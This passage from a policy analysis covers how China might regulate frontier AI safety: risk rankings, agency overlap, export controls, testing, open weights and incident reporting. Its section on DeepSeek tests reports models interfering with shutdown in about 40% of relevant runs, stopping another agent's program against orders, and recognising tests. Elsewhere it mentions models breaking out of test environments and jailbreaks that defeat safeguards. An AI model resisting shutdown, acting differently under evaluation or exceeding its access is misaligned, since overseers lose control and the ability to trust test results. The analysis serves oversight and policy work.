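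But those measures did not cover training or internal use, so the companies' success under them is little evidence of how requiring a licence before training would affect them. Loke also notes that the State Council told regulators to issue narrow prohibitions and avoid deterring good-faith innovation. By September 2025, Geopolitechs observed, the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding rules and was instead keeping its influence through TC260's yearly Framework. A few months later, the CAC did issue a rule on AI companions, after softening it. Growth has not prevented regulation in China, but it has favoured rules that are narrow, inexpensive to comply with and aimed at harms that are already visible.

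### How state experts rank loss of control

MIIT's think tank CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority in a report published on 24 November 2025. According to Concordia AI, CAICT ranked risks by the severity and likelihood of the harm and the maturity of the technology.

| Priority | CAICT's reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious harm, very likely, already visible in current systems | None given |
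| Medium | Fairly low severity, but high likelihood and mature technology | Chatbots leaking data in certain industries |
| Medium to low | Very high severity, but low near-term likelihood and immature technology | Self-aware AI and loss of control |
| Low | Limited reach, or no threat yet to the physical world | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage |

The ranking is a reasonable way to assign this year's inspectors, because regulators have limited staff and chatbots are already leaking data. Some evidence available when CAICT published it also suggested that the most alarming scenarios were remote. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partner institutions had tested seven frontier models on realistic hacking tasks. Some models exploited single flaws, but none got past real defences such as web application firewalls.

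The method has two weaknesses as a guide to making rules. Likelihood and maturity overlap, so a danger from future systems loses points twice for the same reason. CAICT also leaves out preparation time. A leak can be fixed after it happens, but a tested standard for stopping a runaway agent would take years to write and would have to be in place before it was needed.

Multiplying harm by likelihood could reverse the order. If a data leak would cost 10 million yuan and had a 90% chance of happening, the expected loss would be 9 million yuan. If a disaster would cost 10 trillion yuan and had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected loss would be 10 billion yuan. Because nobody knows the true probability of the disaster, this calculation and a low ranking for the disaster are equally open to doubt.

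CAICT's judgement also seems to depend on what it can measure. In its tests of coding models, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. It had no comparable figures for loss of control. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, even though CAICT's president had warned about it publicly. CAICT did ask for long-term monitoring of loss of control and technical preparation for it, so it was not dismissing the risk.

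Other official bodies took a different view that same month. At the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, about 40 experts led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University proposed international emergency procedures for catastrophic AI risks, including suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of models. But the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI, and Concordia AI concluded that experts, not political leaders, were driving the discussion.

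Later official texts judge loss of control to be more likely. TC260's third Framework and Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* essay both describe signs of it in current models. On 3 November, Wang told reporters that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world during the year, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). Such incidents are still rare. Phoenix mentions that Anthropic found three evaluations, out of more than 141,000, in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. But these incidents are already possible, so CAICT's low score for maturity looks out of date.

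The priority that the texts give this danger has changed much less. Qing Yuan listed the threat to human survival last, and TC260's working group on AI safety did not name loss of control among its priorities. CAICT's new tests for loss of control are the kind of preparation CAICT had recommended. Officials can now accept that the danger is real and still regulate data leaks first.

### Which agencies claim frontier AI

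China has no agency with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds a similar one in the United States. The Chinese side looks roughly like this:

| Body | Claim on frontier AI | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Clears chatbots for launch; regulates algorithms, content and data | Concentrates on controlling information |
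| MIIT | Runs industrial policy and many technical standards | Also promotes the industry |
| NDRC | Plans investment and computing infrastructure | Has little technical expertise in model safety |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research and shapes innovation policy | Does not clear models for launch |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in international AI talks | Lacks the rank, budget and expertise to direct the others |
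| Ministry of Public Security | Polices cybercrime and network security | Overlaps with the CAC |
| Ministry of State Security | Handles intelligence and state-security risks | Works largely out of public view |
| The military | Studies military uses and tracks commercial breakthroughs | Reports through a separate chain of command |

The Ministry of Commerce also has a claim to authority over AI, through export controls and trade talks, and the NDRC's claim keeps growing. In July 2026 the NDRC led several departments in issuing an action plan on international AI cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). The plan has sections on rules and standards, governance and ethics, data, and computing power. The CAC, MIIT and the science ministry already issue documents on these subjects.

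Overlapping authority could delay, for example, a proposed rule requiring developers to test a model's hacking ability before using it inside the company. The CAC could claim responsibility because it already reviews chatbots, and the public security ministry could do so because it protects networks. State security officials might know the most about the software flaws that a good test would use, but might not want to share that knowledge. MIIT would probably want its own institutes to write the standard, and the NDRC might object to the cost.

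These bodies could spend months arguing over who receives the results. They might also settle on wording that threatens no one's interests, such as a duty to "strengthen assessment" that a company could meet by writing a memo, because the rule specifies neither a test nor an inspector.

In an essay that Concordia AI summarises, Zhou Hui, who leads the team behind the CASS model law, describes Chinese AI governance as fragmented, with weak implementation, poor coordination and unclear authority. Zhou rejects the idea of developing AI first and regulating it later. Zhi Zhenfeng argues for making rules sector by sector, which would leave authority largely divided.

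Still, there is little public evidence that a dispute between ministries has blocked a rule on frontier AI. Asia Society's argument is mainly about what China can deliver in talks with Washington, and Asia Society infers the domestic problem from the agencies' mandates. Recent cases suggest that agencies can work together, since several jointly issued the AI companion rule and ten adopted the measures on ethics reviews. But the CAC clearly led on the companion rule, and a rule on dangerous capabilities has no such obvious leader. Whichever agency led would also have to solve the technical problem of models that behave differently when they are being tested.

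### The Party's power to decide

The Party can settle disputes that the ministries cannot, because its leading commissions sit above them. A decision by Xi would end most arguments over who is in charge. One of these commissions, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, oversees the CAC. Cai Qi holds positions on both that commission and the national security commission. He is also Xi's chief of staff and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body. Asia Society therefore expects AI warnings that pass through the CAC to reach the top leadership quickly.

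The leadership has also divided responsibility for AI. Among the vice premiers, Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and science policy, Zhang Guoqing oversees industry, and He Lifeng handles trade negotiations with the United States. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design" because Xi has balanced senior leaders' portfolios instead of giving one of them the whole AI agenda. A dispute between the CAC and MIIT could therefore become a dispute between Politburo members, and only Xi clearly outranks all of them.

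Xi has called for measures against loss of control, so an appeal to the top leadership might succeed. But he has not publicly named an agency to write or enforce those measures. A Party decision naming one would remove much of the obstacle of divided authority, even if the agency had to borrow testers from Shanghai or CAICT.

Zhou Hui proposes a narrower solution for emergencies. Once China has a comprehensive AI law, Zhou wants to add a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This would settle who has the authority to stop a dangerous project but leave open who would tell the State Council about the danger.

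### Chip controls and the race with the United States

American export controls limit which advanced chips Chinese companies may buy. On 20 November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced available to China under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the US Commerce Department had just tightened restrictions on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Practitioners in Shanghai told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones and that Chinese developers still trained frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia-class hardware abroad.

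The shortage gives developers an argument against safety duties, because a chip running safety tests cannot be used to train the next model. Several people told Graylin that laboratories short of computing power were more likely to cut corners, and that Washington would supply more of it if it really cared about safety. This is plausible, but it comes from companies that want the chips. More computing power would make testing easier, but it would not give laboratories a reason to test. If they treat safety mainly as compliance, as Graylin found, a legal duty would probably lead to more testing than extra chips would.

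The race also makes restraint look like it would help the other side. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing US leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese official could use the same reasoning to oppose requiring Chinese developers to obtain a licence.

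Chinese officials can even present stronger models as a contribution to safety. Wang said in November that a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international security incident. This was probably the break-in at Hugging Face, where, Loke reports, defenders turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after an American one refused to help. The example is a good argument for giving defenders access to capable models, but that is compatible with testing the models first.

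China's success in AI could make regulation easier. Phoenix reports that researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found Chinese open models had 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, against 15.8% for American ones. If Singer and Sheehan are right that Beijing controls AI more tightly when it feels confident, such figures should help those who want safety rules. But restricting open-weight releases, which are among the hardest to make safe, would put that share of downloads at risk.

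Beijing may be willing to accept part of that cost for strategic reasons. Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. The authorities had met with technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to keep their models closed. Graylin suggests that the laboratories may not have been told about the plan, officials may disagree about it, or it may be narrower than it sounds.

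To enforce an export control on AI models, officials would have to decide which models count as the most capable, and they would need to know about some of them before release. They would need the same information to enforce a frontier safety rule, although an export control would not make a model safe for people in China.

### What talks with Washington could require at home

China and the United States held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue collapsed after the change of US administration. Asia Society says this was mainly because it was staffed by diplomats and security officials who had neither technical expertise nor authority over frontier models.

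China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later, both governments confirmed plans for another round in November and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Tying the talks to trade gives them a regular place on the leaders' agenda, but it also makes them vulnerable if the trade truce breaks down. It also puts the commerce ministry in charge, and that ministry cannot give orders to the CAC or the security services.

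The incident channel is the part most likely to lead to a domestic rule, because the Chinese government can warn Washington about a model that escapes from a laboratory in Hangzhou only if the laboratory tells the government. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a state-media commentary account, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides would need to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to those who fail to report. They would also have to define a "major risk" and decide which kinds of behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.

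Chinese regulators could copy those definitions directly into a reporting duty for developers. In November, Wang called for developers and operators to disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities. Such disclosure was not yet required, and the CAC had removed a duty to report serious hazards from the companion rule only seven months earlier.

Reporting still comes after something has gone wrong. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) therefore proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Before the November summit, Bessent had said he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. To take part on equal terms, China would need testers who can speak for its government, which would give it a reason to strengthen one of its existing institutes.

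The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November produced less than that. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. That goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it places no duty on civilian developers. Michelle Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

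### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also leads its own international project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech in the city. Reported members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, but no major Western democracy. The NPC Standing Committee ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Ratification commits the Chinese state to the organisation but does not add to developers' duties.

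The legislature took less than four months to approve the treaty, while the AI law has been pending since 2023 without a first reading. The comparison is a little unfair because lawmakers only had to approve a finished text, but it shows that the Standing Committee can act quickly on AI when the leadership wants it to.

A country that hosts such an organisation has reason to show that its own rules work. Zhou Hui argues that China needs regulation at home to gain influence over global rules. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai supported an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. If the new organisation adopted such a standard, other members could reasonably ask whether Chinese models met it.

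So far the organisation's members have had priorities other than safety, and its programme centres on training, computing power and data for developing countries. In more than 1,500 submissions to the United Nations' own AI dialogue in July, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked building capacity first. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the CAC would keep to its domestic system and leave the new organisation to represent China abroad. China could lead such a body for years by supplying cheap models and training places, without having to show its partners a binding rule on loss of control.

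## What a frontier safety duty would need to be enforceable

A plausible first rule would require developers to test each frontier model before release for dangerous capabilities and for signs that it could escape human control. To enforce it, officials would have to decide which models it covers, which tests count, and what happens after a bad result. They would also need competent testers with enough access to the models, a way to learn of incidents, and the power to punish developers that ignore the rule. China already has parts of this system, mostly in voluntary form.

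### Which models the duty would cover

China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure that Thorbecke cites. Testing all of them for help with bioweapons would waste scarce specialists' time on models with little knowledge of biology. No binding Chinese rule yet separates the few frontier models from the rest. The scholars' draft of 2024 would separate them by computing power, number of parameters and number of users, while TC260's risk grades depend largely on where people use a system.

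Computing power is the easiest of these to write into a rule, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed limit goes out of date. Chinese companies also train models in rented data centres abroad, where officials would struggle to check how much computing power they used. A limit based on abilities would be more accurate, but officials can learn a model's abilities only by testing it.

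One solution is to test models in two stages. Every model above a modest size would take a cheap automated screening test, and specialists would then test only those that did well on dangerous subjects. Developers would have to report their own models, which the 2024 draft did not require.

The rule would also have to define "release" to include use inside the company, which the generative AI measures leave out. It would need to cover the security of the test environment too, because an earlier deadline would not prevent every accident. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test.

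### Tests and thresholds

Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing have all written tests for frontier risks. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the closest thing China has to a continuous record of the results. It tracks models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers and gives each model a Risk Index in four areas: cyber attacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The index reflects safeguards as well as abilities, which is how the highly capable GPT and Claude models could keep consistently low scores.

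In the year before the platform's first report in 2025, the highest risk index any model had reached rose by 31% for cyber attacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Cyber risk in some Chinese model families, including DeepSeek and Qwen, peaked early and then fell. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. After launching the platform's second version in July, it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

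Some of that last jump may come from changes in the tests between the two versions. Regulators would face the same problem, because they would have to update their tests as models improved while keeping results comparable from year to year.

Crossing Concordia AI's threshold also has no legal effect. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in 2025, none crossed its red lines. Organisations can reasonably set different thresholds, but a developer facing a suspension would cite whichever test it had passed. TC260 would have to choose one set of tests, set the pass marks and say who may change them.

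Even ordinary compliance testing in China needs improvement, according to Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre. He told China Central Television in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. Guardrail tests would help with frontier risks because they show how easily someone could get forbidden advice out of a model. But Wang did not mention tests for weapons or loss of control, which are harder to design than the ones he called for.

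### What tests of DeepSeek's models found

Two Chinese groups published tests of DeepSeek models in the autumn of 2026. Together, the tests show what local evaluators can already do and how much a result depends on how the test is set up.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the August version of DeepSeek's flagship model with and without guardrails (extra controls around the model). It also compared that version with the April version and three rivals, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT 5.6 Sol. In these tests, the August version could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and could help with practical laboratory problems. Its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in every area.

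The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and adapted them to its defences. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most with biology. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's safeguards brittle.

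The other group, Fangcun AI, is a Beijing safety organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University. It ran 34 evaluations of how a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, behaves as an agent. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes one evaluation in which the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere.

| | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
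|---|---|---|
| Model | V4 Pro, August version | V4.1 Flash, October version |
| Funding | DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance | None from DeepSeek |
| Access | Through an API, without seeing inside the model | Through the public API |
| Interference with shutdown | 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, 12% with them | 39% after a warning of imminent shutdown, 2% when told to allow it |
| Main caveat | The model often recognised shutdown tests | The model often seemed to recognise tests |

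The 40% and 39% are different findings despite being close, because Concordia AI added guardrails while Fangcun changed the instructions. If a Chinese standard allowed interference in at most 5% of runs, V4.1 Flash would pass if the testers told it to allow the shutdown and fail badly if they only warned it. A pass mark is therefore meaningless unless the standard also specifies the instructions, the guardrails and the number of attempts.

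Neither group can say how often the models would resist shutdown in normal use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or treat the scenario as a game and behave worse. Concordia AI checked its logs for this and urges caution about its shutdown results in particular. The tests are still good evidence that current Chinese models will sometimes disable a shutdown mechanism, which is enough to justify testing for it. They are weaker grounds for letting one developer launch a model and refusing another.

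Both reports also came too late for a duty that applies before release. Concordia AI published its findings more than three months after the date of the version it tested. Fangcun finished on 25 October, eight days after V4.1 Flash came out. In the week after release, developers put about 33.6 trillion tokens (the units of text that models process) through the model on the platform OpenRouter. Testing before release is possible, though. According to Stan, Tencent worked with Fangcun and another safety firm, Alice, to test its Hy4 model before releasing it.

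### Evaluators and their access

China has people who can run these tests, but no public rule lets them require companies to take part. According to *ChinAI #351*, CAICT's voluntary 2026 programme tests models in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes the results. A company that expects a bad result can therefore avoid testing by not applying.

DeepSeek's arrangement with Concordia AI addresses some of the usual problems of paid evaluation. The evaluator designed and interpreted the tests, DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. But DeepSeek still chose the evaluator and could replace it next time. Under a binding duty, the regulator could assign evaluators from an approved list and collect the fees itself, so that no evaluator would depend on pleasing a particular client.

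Access is a harder problem. An evaluator using an API can see what a model writes and does, but not what happens inside it. That may be enough to learn whether the model can fix a failed virus experiment, but it is a poor way to find out whether the model is hiding its abilities. Evaluators would need a version of the model without safeguards, records of earlier test runs, and ideally a way to study the model's internal activity. Developers will worry about leaks, so the work might have to take place on their premises.

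Publishing the weights solves the access problem completely, since any evaluator can then take the model apart. Unfortunately, so can everyone else.

### Open weights and the limits of recall

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. These include GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, a hacking skill that first appears in a closed American model could appear in a freely downloadable one within a year.

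A regulator cannot recall an open-weight model as it can an ordinary dangerous product, and the developer may never learn of an incident that it has a duty to report. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* stresses that no laboratory can enforce a guardrail once the weights are public. Someone running a downloaded copy of V4 Pro without guardrails therefore gets the version that rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases.

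Some supervision could move to the companies that run models for others. The largest models need specialised hardware, and many users rent it. When the OpenClaw agent spread through China, the industry alliance treated cloud providers as the main point of control, collecting their best practices and running security tests, as AI Safety in China reports. A regulator could require Chinese cloud companies to keep guardrails on the models they host. It could not reach a foreign server or a private machine, however, so the most reliable duties are those that apply before the weights go online:

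- **Test without safeguards.** Evaluators should assume that users will remove them, and should try retraining the model as an attacker would.
- **Release in stages.** The developer could offer the model through an API first and publish the weights only after reviewing how people misuse it.
- **Warn defenders.** If a model can find serious software flaws, the people who maintain the software need time to fix them.
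- **Prove that the risk is manageable.** *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes opening a model only when there is credible evidence that people can effectively reduce its risks.

Z.ai has already tried a staged release, delaying publication of GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. No Chinese rule on frontier risks required the delay, and Z.ai decided how long to wait. Under a binding duty, the evaluator's findings would determine the length of the delay.

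Z.ai also has a serious argument for openness, which is that GLM-5.3 benefits defenders. It reports that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The same article mentions that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Such tools help attackers as well as defenders. Giving only defenders access for a period would keep much of the benefit, but it would put small security teams outside the chosen group at a disadvantage.

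Beijing has shown little wish to stop open releases, which spread Chinese technology and goodwill around the world. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers that officials found the risks acceptable when developers published the weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In October 2026 Concordia AI concluded that China's new export controls on AI were "not the end of open weight". TC260 first discussed open-source risks at length in its second Framework, but the only countermeasure it proposed was stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer found this "unsatisfying".

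Officials may be moving towards a middle position. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*, they may introduce "tiered governance" (*fenji guanli*, 分级管理), with stricter treatment for riskier models. This would suit a frontier safety duty well, because developers could still publish small models freely but would have to show test results before publishing the most capable ones.

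### What Chinese companies publish

If companies published their test methods and results, outsiders could check them and regulators would have less to find out for themselves. But in a Concordia AI survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

Disclosure has improved in places. Alibaba released a report in 2025 on its alignment work, attacks on its own models and content screening, which *AI Safety in China #20* covers. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assesses risks, but found that companies' disclosures still neglected key categories of risk.

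For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mainly on public information and a survey. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, but neither did xAI or Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Missing answers make the grades hard to interpret, because a company that tests carefully in private can look the same as one that does not test at all. DeepSeek reportedly ran private tests in 2025, and a year later it let Concordia AI publish bad results about its main product. That is a step forward, but DeepSeek remains free to keep the next results secret.

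A duty to publish would place little burden on developers. Some details should stay confidential, such as the exact biology questions or a working attack method, but developers could still publish which model was tested, who tested it, the conditions, the scores and what they did about the findings.

### Incident reports and penalties

Testing will miss some dangers, so regulators also need to hear quickly when something goes wrong. Chinese rules already require some incident reporting, and TC260 has issued guidance on AI emergencies. The guidance covers three types of incident: harmful content, data security breaches, and cyber attacks on the service. It sets four severity levels based on the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the social harm, according to AI Safety in China.

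Ranking incidents by business loss or social harm works for a leaked database. But if a model broke out of a test environment and its developers caught it within an hour, there might be no loss or harm, and the incident could rank near the bottom. Regulators would want to hear about such near misses because the next model might not be caught in time. A frontier reporting duty should therefore name the behaviours that must be reported, such as a model copying itself without permission or disabling a shutdown mechanism, whether or not they cause damage.

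Penalties are the weakest part of a rule made without a new law. A ministry can create only small fines by itself, so enforcement would depend mainly on the CAC's power to delay or suspend a service. That power is effective against a company with a popular chatbot, but not against a laboratory that only publishes model weights, because it has no service to suspend.

What triggers a fine also matters more than its size. If regulators punished developers for bad test results, developers would look for evaluators who found nothing. A better rule would impose the heaviest penalties for skipping tests, hiding results or releasing a model despite bad results, and would not punish a company that found a danger and fixed it.

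### The proposal for mandatory frontier safety policies

Zhang and colleagues have the most developed plan for putting such a duty into China's existing system. They want every frontier developer to have a frontier safety policy, a document in which the company commits to act if its models develop certain dangerous abilities. A policy might state that if a model can guide a beginner through growing a pathogen, the company will keep the weights secret and screen every biology question. The policy would also set out how the company tests its models and what it will do in an emergency.

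The plan builds on the two parts of the current filing process. Companies already submit documents about their training data and monitoring, and they would submit the safety policy with them. They also assess their models for 31 risks, and the CAC would add tests for catastrophic ones, possibly the suite written by Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each policy would have to name at least several capability thresholds that the current model has not reached and the safeguards that would apply at each. The government could set the thresholds or let companies choose them.

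Zhang and colleagues justify this through China's Emergency Response Law, which divides the handling of disasters into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Safety policies belong to the first two, and Zhang and colleagues compare the tests to the seismic monitoring that gives early warning of earthquakes. The argument is shrewd because it presents frontier safety as part of a system that officials already run and the leadership has already extended to AI.

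| Requirement | What the proposal offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Uses the existing filing system | Models that never go through filing |
| Tests | An existing Chinese test suite | The pass marks |
| Evaluator | Company testing with government oversight | Who verifies the company's results |
| Action after a bad result | Safeguards planned in advance | Whether the state sets minimum safeguards |
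| Incidents | Emergency plans and direct channels to the authorities | Deadlines and definitions |
| Penalties | Refusal of approval to launch | Developers that publish weights but offer no service |

The proposal is strongest on what should happen after a bad result. Without an agreed plan, a company would have to decide whether to delay a valuable model just as its competitors were about to launch theirs. With a written commitment, the company makes that decision earlier, when it has less to lose.

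The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on filing, which misses internal use and may miss a release of model weights alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other limits: safety policies deal best with dangers people can foresee and measure, companies may underreport, and government systems may become rigid. They also suggest writing the duty into a future AI law, which could cover the cases that filing misses.

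Experience abroad supports making the policies binding. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. A binding Chinese rule would remove that difficulty among Chinese companies, though they could still complain that American rivals had no such duty.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Both laws rely mainly on transparency. The proposal for China, which is still only an idea, would let the state block a launch.

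### How independently and evenly regulators enforce

Chinese regulators can act forcefully when the leadership wants them to. In November 2020 they halted Ant Group's stock market listing days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulation. An independent regulator might have acted on the same financial risks, but many observers saw the decision as political because of its timing. The CAC is a Party body as well as a state regulator, so it is unlikely to hold up a model that the leadership regards as a national achievement.

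AI enforcement often comes in bursts. According to Agentic Phenomenology's news digest *China AI* (2026), the CAC announced penalties in late April 2026 against platforms that had failed to label AI-generated content. The labelling rule had been in force for almost eight months. Such campaigns can frighten a whole industry into complying with a simple rule, but they suit frontier testing badly because every major release needs a check, including those between campaigns.

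Enforcement is also uneven between companies and places. After the rule on AI companions, the largest apps removed more than they had to, while many small ones carried on as before. This would matter less for frontier models, since few developers can train them. A bigger worry is that local governments may protect local companies. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions or tampered with monitors to protect their factories, and the central government had to send its own inspectors. A city that has invested in an AI laboratory would have similar reasons to test it leniently.

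China's civil nuclear industry suggests that regulators can do competent technical work without being independent of the Party. National agencies oversee the plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects some facilities. The equivalent for frontier AI would be a central testing team that reports to Beijing rather than to the developer's local government, with outside evaluators repeating some of its tests. The team could still give in to political pressure from above, but a developer and its local government would find it harder to hide a bad result from the leaders who have asked for AI to stay under human control.
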